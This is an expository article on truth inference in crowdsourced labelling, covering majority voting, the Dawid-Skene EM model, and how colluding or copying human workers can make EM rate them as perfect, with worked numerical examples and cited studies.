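# Collusion-robust truth inference in crowdsourced labelling

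## How labels from many workers are combined into one answer

In crowdsourced labelling, many people are asked over the internet to label items of data, such as photographs or sentences, by choosing from a fixed list. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and test machine-learning systems, and developers of large language models use them to fine-tune their models. ImageNet, a collection of photographs behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million labels from some 25,000 workers on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*).

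Any single label may be wrong, because workers are seldom experts, some are careless, and some click at random to collect the pay. The platform therefore buys several labels for each task from different workers. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial platform where 2,413 workers gave about six million labels to 999,799 tasks, or six per task. Experts could supply the true labels, but they are usually too slow or too expensive, which is why the platform uses a crowd. It has to work out the true labels from the workers' answers alone, and usually has to estimate the workers' accuracies as well. This problem is called truth inference.

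### Majority voting

The simplest method, majority voting, takes the most common answer. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, report that it is still the most common method in practice. It is popular because it has no settings to tune and is fast, taking 3.5 seconds where a model that also estimates the difficulty of each task took more than three hours.

Majority voting has the weakness that it counts every vote equally. Suppose six workers answer a question with two options. One is right 90% of the time, the other five are right 60% of the time, and all six err independently. A majority vote, with ties broken by a coin flip, is right about 77% of the time. The best worker alone would be right 90% of the time, so adding the other five labels makes the result worse. A platform could avoid this if it knew which workers were accurate, but it would have to learn that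 without an answer key.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard way to combine labels from many workers comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records, even when nobody knew the patient's true response.

Their model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible true label and one column for each label the worker might give. The entry $C_i(k,l)$ is the probability that worker $i$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. Someone who screens comments for abuse might pass 95% of the harmless ones and catch only 60% of the abusive ones:

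| True label | Worker answers "harmless" | Worker answers "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Abusive | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A single accuracy figure would hide the fact that this worker's "abusive" is much better evidence than the same worker's "harmless".

With $K$ possible labels, this detailed model has $K(K-1)$ free numbers to estimate for each worker, which is 90 when there are ten labels. The one-coin model has only one, the probability $p_i$ that worker $i$ labels a task correctly. It assumes that $p_i$ is the same for every task, whatever the true label, and that errors are equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, prove accuracy guarantees for both models and find that the one-coin model needs much milder conditions on the number of tasks. The rest of this section mostly uses the one-coin model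 because its arithmetic is easier to follow.

### The two steps of expectation-maximisation

The platform knows neither the true labels nor each worker's accuracy, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate both. EM starts from a guess at one and uses it to compute the other. It estimates each worker's accuracy by counting how often their answers match the estimated labels, and uses those accuracies to compute how probable each label is. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

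Write $x_{ij}$ for the label that worker $i$ gave to task $j$, and $q_j(k)$ for the current probability that the true label of task $j$ is $k$. The first step computes these probabilities from the current accuracies. If all labels are equally common to begin with,

$$q_j(k) \;\propto\; \prod_{i:\,x_{ij}=k} p_i \;\prod_{i:\,x_{ij}\neq k} \frac{1-p_i}{K-1},$$

where the products run over the workers who labelled task $j$, and the platform rescales the results so that they sum to one. The second step regrades the workers. If worker $i$ labelled $n_i$ tasks,

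$$p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} q_j(x_{ij}).$$

A worker's new accuracy is the share of their answers that match the estimated labels, with partial credit when the estimate is uncertain.

For example, in one round on one task, three workers have current accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first answers A and the other two answer B. The product for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. After rescaling, A has probability 0.8, even though most of the workers chose B. The regrading then credits the first worker with 0.8 of a correct answer on this task and the other two with 0.2 each.

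With full confusion matrices, the steps are similar. The first step multiplies the relevant matrix entries together and by an estimate of how common each label is. The second recounts how often each worker gave each answer to tasks of each estimated class.

Each round of EM raises the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed answers under the model, or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". However, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, EM is only certain to reach a local optimum, a set of estimates that no small change improves, and different starting points can lead to different optima.

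### How much one worker's vote is worth

The first step looks like a product of probabilities, but it is really a weighted vote. Take a task with two options, A and B, and divide the probability of A by the probability of B. Each worker who answered A contributes a factor $p_i/(1-p_i)$ to this ratio, and each worker who answered B contributes the inverse. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

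$$\ln\frac{q_j(A)}{q_j(B)} \;=\; \sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=A} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=B} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Each worker's vote has weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds of being right, where $p$ is the worker's accuracy, and the option with the larger total wins. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors if the accuracies are known, the errors are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For every pattern of answers, the rule picks the option that makes the pattern more probable, and no other rule can do better on any pattern.

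A worker with accuracy 0.9 has weight ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and a worker with accuracy 0.6 has weight ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. In the example of the six workers, the five weak workers have a combined weight of 2.03, so the strong worker outvotes them even when they all agree. Six weak workers would outvote the strong one, with a combined weight of 2.43.

A worker's weight is zero at accuracy 0.5, because a coin flip carries no information. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so an answer from a worker who is wrong 90% of the time counts as evidence for the opposite label. As accuracy approaches 1, the weight grows without limit. At 0.99 it is 4.60, which is more than the combined weight of eleven workers at 0.6. Berend and Kontorovich note that an accuracy estimated from few answers can come out at exactly 0 or 1, which makes the weight infinite. An error in a worker's estimated accuracy therefore does the most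 damage when the estimate is very high.

If all workers are equally accurate and better than chance, the weights are equal and the rule is equivalent to majority voting, so weighting helps only when workers differ in accuracy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves this equivalence for combining the answers of language models, which justifies a simple vote over repeated answers from a single model.

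### The premises

The argument so far leans on premises that are easy to run together and that fail for different reasons.

One assumption is that a worker's error rates are fixed, so the same confusion matrix applies to easy and hard tasks, and to the first week and the sixth month. Real workers are less consistent. Wang and colleagues compared workers' overall accuracy with their accuracy on single batches of tasks and found gaps that could exceed 50 percentage points. This affected the inferred labels only modestly. Running the Dawid-Skene method separately on each batch, where accuracy has less time to drift, raised its share of correct labels from 94.8% to 95.2%.

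Conditional independence is a different matter. It says that, given the true label, one worker's answer tells nothing about another's:

$$P(x_{1j},\dots,x_{mj}\mid y_j=k) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(x_{ij}\mid y_j=k),$$

where $y_j$ is the true label of task $j$. This does not mean that workers' answers are unrelated. Two good workers agree most of the time, but under the model they agree only because both are tracking the same truth. A blurred photograph that misleads everyone in the same way already breaks the premise, with no bad intent on anyone's part. The premise is what allows the platform to multiply probabilities, or equivalently to add up weights, as if each answer were a fresh piece of evidence. Berend and Kontorovich make two assumptions for the optimal vote, independence and equally common options, and regard only independence as truly restrictive, since a platform can easily estimate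 from data how common each option is.

The remaining premise concerns where EM starts. Take any set of estimated labels and accuracies for tasks with two options. Swap every label for its opposite and replace every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$. In the original version, a worker with accuracy 0.8 answers A with probability 0.8 when the truth is A. In the mirror version the truth is B and the worker's accuracy is 0.2, so the worker still answers A with probability 0.8. The same holds for every answer in the data. The two versions fit exactly equally well, and collecting more labels cannot separate them. In one of them the crowd is mostly right, and in the other it is mostly wrong about everything. (With more options and full confusion matrices the same trouble arises for every reshuffling of the label names.)

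An assumption from outside the data has to break the tie. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones: every worker is right at least half the time, the average worker is, or one particular worker is. Zhang and colleagues use the assumption about the average worker in their one-coin algorithm. If the mean of the initial accuracy estimates falls below chance, the algorithm flips them all before EM begins.

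More often, the platform starts EM from the majority vote, which is closer to the correct solution than to the flipped one as long as the majority is usually right. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, argue that this start, with a check after fitting, virtually eliminates the risk of a flipped solution. They argue that a flip would become likely only if more than half of the labels were wrong, and they consider such data uninformative anyway. This dismissal seems too quick, because a crowd that is reliably wrong still provides plenty of information, which the platform could recover using a few tasks with known answers. Without those tasks, the platform could not tell from the labels that the crowd was wrong.

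### Where the method stands

Dawid-Skene became standard largely because it did better than voting on real data and needed little computation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of tasks and workers, both steps have simple formulas, and it also estimates how reliable each worker is. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on five real datasets, Dawid-Skene, when started from the majority vote, made fewer errors than the vote itself on all five. The error rate dropped from 24.1% to 11.1% on identifying birds and from 26.9% to 15.7% on judging web search results, with smaller gains on the other three. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) called it the dominant model for crowd labelling.

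Li and colleagues found, however, that majority voting beat most truth-inference models on many real datasets, and that methods based on confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than majority voting. They attribute this to real projects often buying five or more labels per task from mostly good workers, which leaves few errors for a more complex method to correct. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, still describe majority voting as the most common way to aggregate labels, and contrast it with Dawid-Skene.

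The newest comparison, by Wullschleger and colleagues, fits that explanation well. They scored both methods with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed and false labels. The table orders their six datasets by how much the workers differed in accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels per task | Spread of worker accuracy (standard deviation, points) | Majority vote, F1 | Dawid-Skene, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
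| MusicGenres | 4.2 | 24.4 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| SentimentPolarity | 5.6 | 17.2 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Dopanim (animal photographs) | 5.0 | 14.6 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 10.0 | 12.4 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR10N (small images) | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR10H (small images) | 51.4 | 5.7 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Dawid-Skene beats the vote on five of the six datasets, though its lead on RTE and CIFAR10H is within the margin of error. The gains are largest where workers differ most and disappear where they are similar, roughly as the theory of weights predicts. On CIFAR10N it does slightly worse than the vote, probably because three labels per image are too few to estimate a ten-by-ten matrix well for each of 747 workers. Models that also account for the difficulty of each task scored best on four of the six datasets, by small margins.

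Other recent work is split in the same way. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid-Skene scores six to seven points higher than majority voting with three to seven votes per item, and about three points higher when no annotator is adversarial. The votes in that test were independent by design, which is the condition Dawid-Skene was built for. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses Dawid-Skene as one of three standard baselines, to approximate the optimal vote on platforms without true labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models by majority vote, on the grounds that complex aggregation models tend to overfit when there are ten to twenty fairly good annotators.

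Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most of this literature assumes workers are independent of one another. Workers violate this assumption of conditional independence when they coordinate their answers.

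## What counts as collusion between workers

For truth inference, two workers collude when they coordinate their answers and conditional independence fails as a result. Suppose two workers each answer 80% of two-option tasks correctly. If they work separately, both are wrong on 4% of tasks (0.2 × 0.2). If one copies the other, both are wrong on 20%. Each worker's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a platform can't tell from the accuracies alone whether one worker was copying.

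Song and colleagues write this down for pairs of workers. Take workers $a$ and $b$, who collude on any given task with probability $H_{ab}$. When they do not collude, each answers according to their own confusion matrix, $C_a$ or $C_b$. When they do, they submit one shared label, which follows a separate confusion matrix $B_{ab}$. For a task $j$ with true label $k$,

$$P(x_{aj}=l,\;x_{bj}=l' \mid y_j=k) \;=\; (1-H_{ab})\,C_a(k,l)\,C_b(k,l') \;+\; H_{ab}\,B_{ab}(k,l)\,\mathbf{1}[l=l'],$$

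where the last factor is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 otherwise. With $H_{ab}=0$ this is the ordinary Dawid-Skene model. Values between 0 and 1 describe a pair who collude on some tasks and work alone on the rest, and a worker can have different partners on different tasks. Dependence also spreads through a group. If $a$ copies from $b$, and $b$ worked out the answer with a third worker $c$, then $a$'s answer depends on $c$'s, although $a$ and $c$ may never have been in contact.

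### Joint work, copying and Sybil accounts

*Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes three forms of collusion. In duplicated submission, a group works out an answer together and each member submits it to get paid. In group plagiarism, one worker does the tasks and the others copy, or at worst nobody does them and the group submits a made-up answer. In the third form, one person opens several accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and submits the same answer from each.

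A repeated answer may reflect the thought of several people, one person or nobody, but it looks the same in the platform's table of labels. Having several accounts does not by itself count as collusion. If a person has five accounts but no two of them label the same task, the labels on each task are no less independent.

Chen and colleagues use a picture of a butterfly to show how copying can change the result of a vote. Three workers answer "leaf", two answer "butterfly" and one answers "bird", so "leaf" wins. But two of the three copied "leaf" from the third, and without the copies "butterfly" would win. In a companion example, six independent workers label a hummingbird, and four of them answer "hummingbird". If a platform mistook three of those answers for copies and deleted them, "hummingbird", "bee" and "leaf" would tie with one vote each.

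### Saving effort and changing the result

Most colluding workers probably want to be paid without doing the work. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, call this non-adversarial collusion, because the group does not care what result the platform gets. Other groups want a particular result. Song and colleagues recall that in 2004 Amazon's Canadian site accidentally revealed who had written thousands of anonymous book reviews. Many came from friends, relatives or competitors of the book's author.

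Colluding workers' answers depend on their motive. According to KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, people who want to raise or lower a product's score typically rate most products close to the average, to look ordinary, and save their extreme ratings for a few targets. A group that wants to save effort copies its leader on everything, with small changes to avoid getting caught. The table shows part of the data from KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, in which five people rated five products from 1 to 10.

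| Rater | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Independent | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Colluding | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Colluding | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Colluding | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The colluders' ratings never differ by more than three points, while the two independent raters' differ by six on the first product. Since the colluders' ratings are not identical, assuming that they share one label is a simplification, though it is more reasonable when workers choose from a short list of labels.

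Workers who copy to save effort also change the result, even if they don't mean to. The average rating of product 5 is 4.0, but it would be 3.3 if the colluding group counted as one person. In the full data, collusion shifted the average by at least 5.3% for half of the 20 products, and by 17.9% for the worst affected. The direction of the shift depends on whose opinion the group copies.

### What only looks like collusion

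A single worker who is wrong on every task may be acting in bad faith but is not colluding. The Dawid-Skene model handles such a worker well by giving their vote a negative weight. It also handles a small group whose members are all wrong on every task. The true label determines all their answers, so once it is known, one member's answer gives no further information about another's, and conditional independence holds even though they coordinate. On a strict reading of the definition, this group does not collude. In simulations by Song and colleagues, the one-coin model still inferred the labels very accurately when three of the ten workers behaved this way. It failed when the three gave wrong answers together on only half of the tasks and worked honestly on the rest.

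Good workers agree most of the time anyway, so agreement is less suspicious the more accurate the workers are. Chen and colleagues give the probability that $r$ independent workers, each with accuracy $p$, return identical answers to $M$ tasks with $K$ options:

$$\left(p^{\,r} + \frac{(1-p)^r}{(K-1)^{r-1}}\right)^{M}.$$

The probability that independent workers agree on a task is the probability that all of them are right plus the probability that all make the same mistake. For ten tasks with three options each, two workers with accuracy 0.95 have a 36% chance of giving identical answers throughout. At accuracy 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 18,000. Chen and colleagues report a far smaller number for accuracy 0.5, which does not follow from their formula. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of collusion than agreement is. Two independent workers with accuracy 0.95 are both wrong on about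 one task in 400, but if one copies the other, they are both wrong on about one in 20.

Some tasks, like the blurred photograph, mislead everyone. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and workers are right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 55% on the hard ones. Each worker is right 75% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent, two workers would both be wrong on 6.25% of tasks. They are actually both wrong on 10.25%, because both tend to fail on the hard tasks. Any two workers share these errors, whereas colluders share more errors with each other than with the rest of the crowd.

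Honest workers who share a blind spot can be hard to tell from colluders. Suppose two people screening comments each miss 40% of the abusive ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same comment 16% of the time. If they miss comments because neither knows a certain slang, they could miss the same comment up to 40% of the time. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues accept that raters with very similar tastes could pass for colluders, but argue that such similarity is unlikely across many unrelated products. This argument is weaker for labels, because a blind spot can affect every task of the same kind. Workers who get their answers from the same language model also share its mistakes, even if they never communicate. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats this as a form of collusion.

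The labels can show at most that some workers' answers depend on each other. The platform needs other evidence, such as an admission or a shared browser, to find out whether those workers coordinated.

### Three friends who discuss every task

Suppose three friends label the same tasks. They discuss each one in good faith, settle on the best answer they can find, and each submit it. The platform then counts their shared opinion three times.

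Suppose each friend alone is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and their discussion works like a majority vote. Their joint answer is then right 78.4% of the time. Two outsiders, also right 70% of the time, label the same tasks. If all five worked separately, a majority vote would be right 83.7% of the time. When the three friends all submit their joint answer, they always outvote the two outsiders, so accuracy falls to 78.4%.

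A platform that knew about the friends could count their answer once, with a weight that reflects its accuracy. The two outsiders would then outvote the friends whenever both outsiders gave the same opposing answer, and accuracy would rise to 81.9%. It would not return to 83.7%, because the joint answer does not show whether the friends were unanimous or split two to one.

Discussion can work better than a vote, since one friend may notice something that convinces the others. If the joint answer were right 90% of the time, the platform would do best to follow it whatever the outsiders said, so counting it three times would not reduce accuracy. But the platform would be far too confident, because one such answer favours its label by 9 to 1, while three independent answers of the same quality would favour it by 729 to 1.

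The damage grows with the size of the colluding group. Song and colleagues simulated ten workers who are right 70% of the time, whether they work alone or together, and found that majority voting was much less accurate when five of them shared their answers than when three did. An exact calculation, with ties broken by a coin flip, gives 90% accuracy when all ten work separately, 84% when three always share one answer, and 72% when five do.

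Whether the friends are colluding depends on the definition. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues define collusion as sharing information or deciding jointly, against explicit or implicit social rules, in a way that brings an unfair advantage. By that definition, it matters whether the platform had forbidden discussion. Chen and colleagues use the term for duplicated submission, which is exactly what the friends did. Their usage is more helpful for inferring labels, because accuracy falls by the same amount whether or not the friends broke a rule.

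The platform has good reason to count the friends' answer only once, but because they acted in good faith, it has little reason to ban them or withhold their pay. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Suri and colleagues, 2016) recommends separating tasks that are open to group work from those that need independent answers, and suggests explicitly instructing workers not to collaborate where it would spoil the results.

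### How often workers coordinate

Workers like the three friends may well exist. Between 2013 and 2015, Gray and colleagues surveyed workers on four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, and interviewed 118 workers in India. They found that workers helped each other open accounts, find well-paid tasks and do the work itself. One married couple handed tasks to each other according to who was better at them. About 10% of the workers surveyed said they typically asked other workers for help, directly or on a forum, when they did not understand a task's instructions.

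Much of this help leaves the answers conditionally independent. When a husband does a task from his wife's account, the platform still gets one answer from one person, although the account's error rates now combine two people's errors. Independence fails if the couple confer and then submit answers to the same task from both accounts. Gray and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

*The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) maps which Mechanical Turk workers talk to each other. In 2015, Yin and colleagues paid workers $1 each to choose a nickname, exchange it with workers they knew, and report their contacts. Of the 10,354 who took part, 13.4% had a link to at least one other worker, and 59.1% used a forum for Mechanical Turk workers. The true network may be denser, since some workers probably did not report their contacts. Workers talked mostly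 about which tasks were worth taking. Yin and colleagues ask whether workers also share answers, but they did not collect data on this.

The best evidence of collusion is the rating data of KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, because the colluders admitted it. A large, anonymous e-commerce company provided ratings of 20 products by 123 people. Of these people, 36 (29%) later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 members. People seldom confess to something they did not do, so these cases are probably genuine, though other colluders may have kept quiet.

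The 29% is not an estimate for crowdsourcing in general. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased towards collusion. The company released only part of the surveys, and the rest contained no known cases. The ratings are also opinions, with no true label to compare them with.

The evidence is weaker for labelling tasks. Chen and colleagues searched a public dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers had sorted 333 websites by how adult their content was. They found 21 groups of repeated answers and classed 11 as suspected collusion because removing them made the inferred labels more accurate. But removing careless workers' answers could also improve accuracy, and nobody confirmed that any of the 11 groups had colluded.

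The newest figures, for people with several accounts, are much higher. Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025), in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, re-examined two studies of login systems they had run on Mechanical Turk in 2022. Both studies admitted only accounts with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. In the first, 558 participants each invented a password, and many accounts used the same unusual one. After checking how common each password was in a collection of leaked passwords, the researchers attributed about a third of the accounts to 31 people, who each controlled between 2 and 57 accounts.

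The second study, with about 700 participants, stored a random four-digit PIN in each participant's browser. Anyone who returned in the same browser with a different account would get the same PIN if the software put both accounts in the same experimental group. About 55% of the accounts shared a PIN with another account in their group.

Wang, Jui and Thorpe put the probability of a chance match in the largest group at 0.00016, but that is roughly the probability of a match on one particular PIN. With 10,000 possible PINs, about six pairs of accounts would match by chance across the four groups. Chance matches therefore explain only about a dozen of the 384 accounts they flagged, so the finding still holds. Some shared browsers may belong to households with several workers. A bigger limitation is that neither study involved labelling. One person's accounts damage truth inference only if they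 label the same tasks, and neither study shows how often that happens.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often workers coordinate their labels. Companies keep most of their data private, and workers who admit to collusion risk losing their pay. Researchers therefore rely heavily on artificial colluders. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues generated 5,100 artificial sets of ratings to supplement their one real dataset, and Chen and colleagues added artificial colluding groups to two public datasets.

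## Why expectation-maximisation mistakes agreement for accuracy

Ten workers label a long list of tasks, each with two equally common options, and the platform receives only their answers. Seven workers are honest, make errors independently and are each right 70% of the time. The other three flip one coin per task and all submit the result, so each is right half the time.

A majority vote of the seven honest workers alone is right 87% of the time. Adding the three colluders, with a coin flip to break ties, lowers this to 74%. EM does worse than either vote, even though it estimates each worker's accuracy and gives more weight to those it rates as accurate. Its labels are right 50% of the time, and it rates the three colluders as perfect.

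Most of the harm comes from the three sharing a coin. If they flipped separate coins, the majority vote would be right 82% of the time, and EM could learn from enough tasks that their answers carry no information.

### How the colluders' rating rises

Suppose EM starts from the majority vote, as it usually does. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that in every round it assigns each task the more probable label, instead of weighting both labels by their probabilities. The figures below are averages over a very large number of tasks.

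EM overestimates the colluders' accuracy because it compares their labels with answers that their own votes helped to choose. Their label wins the initial vote whenever at least three of the seven honest workers also give it, and half the time when exactly two do. It wins 98% of the time when the coin lands on the true label, and 51% of the time when it lands on the wrong one, because some honest workers make the same mistake. EM therefore estimates each colluder's accuracy at 0.75, the average of these two rates, when it is really 0.5. It estimates each honest worker's accuracy at 0.67, which is slightly too low, because it counts their correct answers as wrong on tasks where the colluders' wrong label won.

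EM then turns these accuracies into weights. A colluder's vote gets a weight of 1.09 and an honest vote 0.70, so the three colluders together count for 4.7 honest votes, up from three. This changes the result on the tasks, about 17% of the list, where five honest workers oppose the colluders and two side with them. Those tasks were tied in the opening vote, and now the colluders win all of them. Honest workers can still outvote the group only when six or seven of them oppose it.

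These extra wins raise the colluders' estimated accuracy to 0.83 and lower the honest workers' to 0.63. The group's combined vote now has the weight of nine honest votes. There are only seven honest workers, so the shared coin decides every task from here on.

| Stage | Labels correct | Estimated accuracy, colluders | Estimated accuracy, honest workers | Weight of the group, in honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
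| Majority vote | 74% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| After one round | 66% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 9.0 |
| After two rounds | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | unlimited |

Another round changes nothing. The colluders agree with the estimated labels on every task, and the honest workers agree with those labels on half the tasks, so the honest votes have no weight. The standard version of EM, which divides the credit, reaches the same result in much the same way, with its estimate of the colluders' accuracy rising from 0.75 to 0.84, 0.98 and then 1.00.

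The estimates make the crowd look like three excellent workers and seven who click at random. If the platform used these estimates to decide whom to keep, it would dismiss all seven honest workers.

### The false solution fits the data better

EM can get stuck in a local optimum, in which case a more thorough search might find the true accuracies. One can check this by comparing the likelihood of the answers under EM's estimates with their likelihood under the true accuracies. If the true accuracies gave the higher likelihood, the search would be the problem.

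Take $n$ honest workers and $k$ colluders who share a coin flip. Suppose first that the model has the true accuracies. It assumes that the colluders err independently, so it treats their answers as $k$ separate coin flips that happened to match, with probability $(1/2)^k$. The honest workers' answers add their joint entropy $H_n$, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of their pattern of answers. The average log-likelihood per task is then

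$$-k\ln 2 - H_n.$$

Now suppose that the model takes the shared label as the truth. The true label costs one coin flip, the colluders' answers follow with certainty, and each honest answer looks like a separate coin flip. The average log-likelihood per task is

$$-\ln 2 - n\ln 2.$$

The false solution therefore fits better whenever

$$(k-1)\ln 2 \;>\; n\ln 2 - H_n.$$

The left side is what the model gains by explaining $k$ identical coin flips as one, and the right side is what it loses by treating the agreement among honest workers as chance. That loss is small because workers who are right 70% of the time do not agree very strongly. For seven of them, $n\ln 2$ is 4.85 and $H_n$ is 4.66, so the right side is about 0.19. Two colluders are enough, since they make the left side $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

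With three colluders, the false solution leads by 1.20 per task, which makes the answers to a typical task about 3.3 times as probable as they are under the true accuracies. The error therefore comes from the model, and even a perfect search would not return the true accuracies. More accurate honest workers are harder to override. If the seven were right 90% of the time, the right side would be 1.89 and it would take four colluders to override them.

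*Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system that combines labels from rules written by its users, gives a similar example. Five of ten rules always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. Maximum likelihood under the independence assumption estimates the accuracy of the identical rules at 100% and that of the independent ones at 50%. The inequality above holds narrowly, with 2.77 on the left and 2.49 on the right. With four identical rules instead of five, the true accuracies would fit better than these estimates.

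EM can give the platform better labels when it fails to find the most likely solution. With two colluders in the ten-worker example instead of three, the false solution still has the higher likelihood. But the standard version of EM, started from the majority vote, moves back towards the true accuracies and produces labels that are 87% correct. (If it commits to one label per task, it stops at the majority vote's labels, which are 81% correct.) Running EM from many starting points and keeping the solution that fits best, a common remedy for local optima, could replace these good labels with random ones.

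With three colluders, however, even if EM started very close to the true accuracies, each round would enlarge a small error in the colluders' estimated accuracy by about 14%, until the inferred labels followed the shared coin.

### Why more tasks do not help

More data usually helps because chance errors average out, but the false solution's lead is about the same on every task, so it adds up. After 100 tasks, the answers are about $10^{52}$ times as probable under the false solution as under the true accuracies. The platform might reach the wrong conclusion from a short list of tasks, and it is practically certain to do so from a long one.

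More honest labels on each task would help, because the false solution would then have to account for more agreement among honest workers. But against three colluders, the true accuracies fit the labels better than the false solution only when at least 25 honest workers label every task.

In this example, a platform that knew the true accuracies would be safe, because it would give the colluders a weight of zero. Knowing the accuracies is not always enough. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study rules that take each judge's individual behaviour as known but assume that judges are conditionally independent. In their simplest case, each judge says "yes" half the time whatever the truth is, so a single answer carries no information. But the judges tend to give the same answer as each other, right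 or wrong, when the true label is "yes", and they do not when it is "no".

A rule that assumes independence can only output the more common label in that case, however many judges it has. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove a version in which every judge is better than chance. The independence-based rule keeps making errors there because the judges sometimes agree on the wrong label and the rule treats their agreement as decisive. Both cases are artificial and unlikely among real judges, but they show that measuring each worker's accuracy perfectly is not a complete solution.

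*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) reports the closest test of the ten-worker example on real labels. It added artificial workers to four public datasets with 10 or 20 labels per task, until the added workers supplied half of all labels. In one version each added worker answered at random, and in the other they all submitted the same random label. Dawid-Skene and GLAD, a related method that also models task difficulty, withstood the independent guessers on all four datasets. When the added workers shared their labels, both methods and majority voting lost accuracy significantly on every dataset.

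Ueda and colleagues also found that giving less weight to answers from workers who label a large share of the tasks consistently improved all three methods. However, the artificial colluders labelled every task while most real workers labelled only some, which made the colluders easy to single out. This weighting would not single out a group that labelled no more tasks than anyone else.

### Groups that are always wrong and groups that are sometimes honest

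In the ten-worker example, the three colluders cannot spoil the labels by always giving the wrong answer. The opening majority vote is right only 49% of the time, and EM estimates the colluders' accuracy at 0.51 and the honest workers' at 0.63. This gives the colluders' votes almost no weight, so the honest majority decides and 87% of the labels are right. The colluders agree with only 13% of these labels, so EM gives them a negative weight. Their shared answer then counts as 5.9 honest votes for the opposite label, which is always the correct one. After another round or two, every label is correct.

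The outcome changes if the colluders are wrong only some of the time. The table keeps the same seven honest workers and varies how often the colluders' shared label is wrong, with the coin flip as the 50% case.

| Tasks on which the colluders are wrong | Majority vote, labels correct | EM, labels correct | Colluders' final estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 1.00 |
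| 80% | 59% | 80% | 0.00 |
| 100% | 49% | 100% | 0.00 |

In every row, EM's final labels either match the colluders' answers on all tasks or contradict them on all tasks. The labels contradict the answers if the colluders are wrong often enough. If the colluders are mostly right, the labels match their answers, so EM mislabels every task the colluders get wrong.

The 20% row is the most worrying for a platform because four labels in five are correct, so little seems wrong. But on the tasks where the colluders give the wrong answer, EM gets none right, whereas the majority vote gets 49% right and the honest workers alone would get 87%. After the initial vote, EM estimates the colluders' accuracy at 0.89, which already gives the group as much weight as 7.7 honest votes.

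The colluders' high rating is fairly close to the truth, since they are right 80% of the time, more often than the honest workers. If the platform knew that figure exactly and still assumed independence, it would give the group the weight of 4.9 honest votes and get two-thirds of the affected tasks wrong. The model has one set of error rates for each worker, so honest answers on some tasks increase a worker's influence on all the others. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* points out that a model does not cover colluding adversaries if it assumes that a worker's chance of error is the same on every task. A full confusion matrix does not fix this, since the group can be wrong on a few tasks of each true label.

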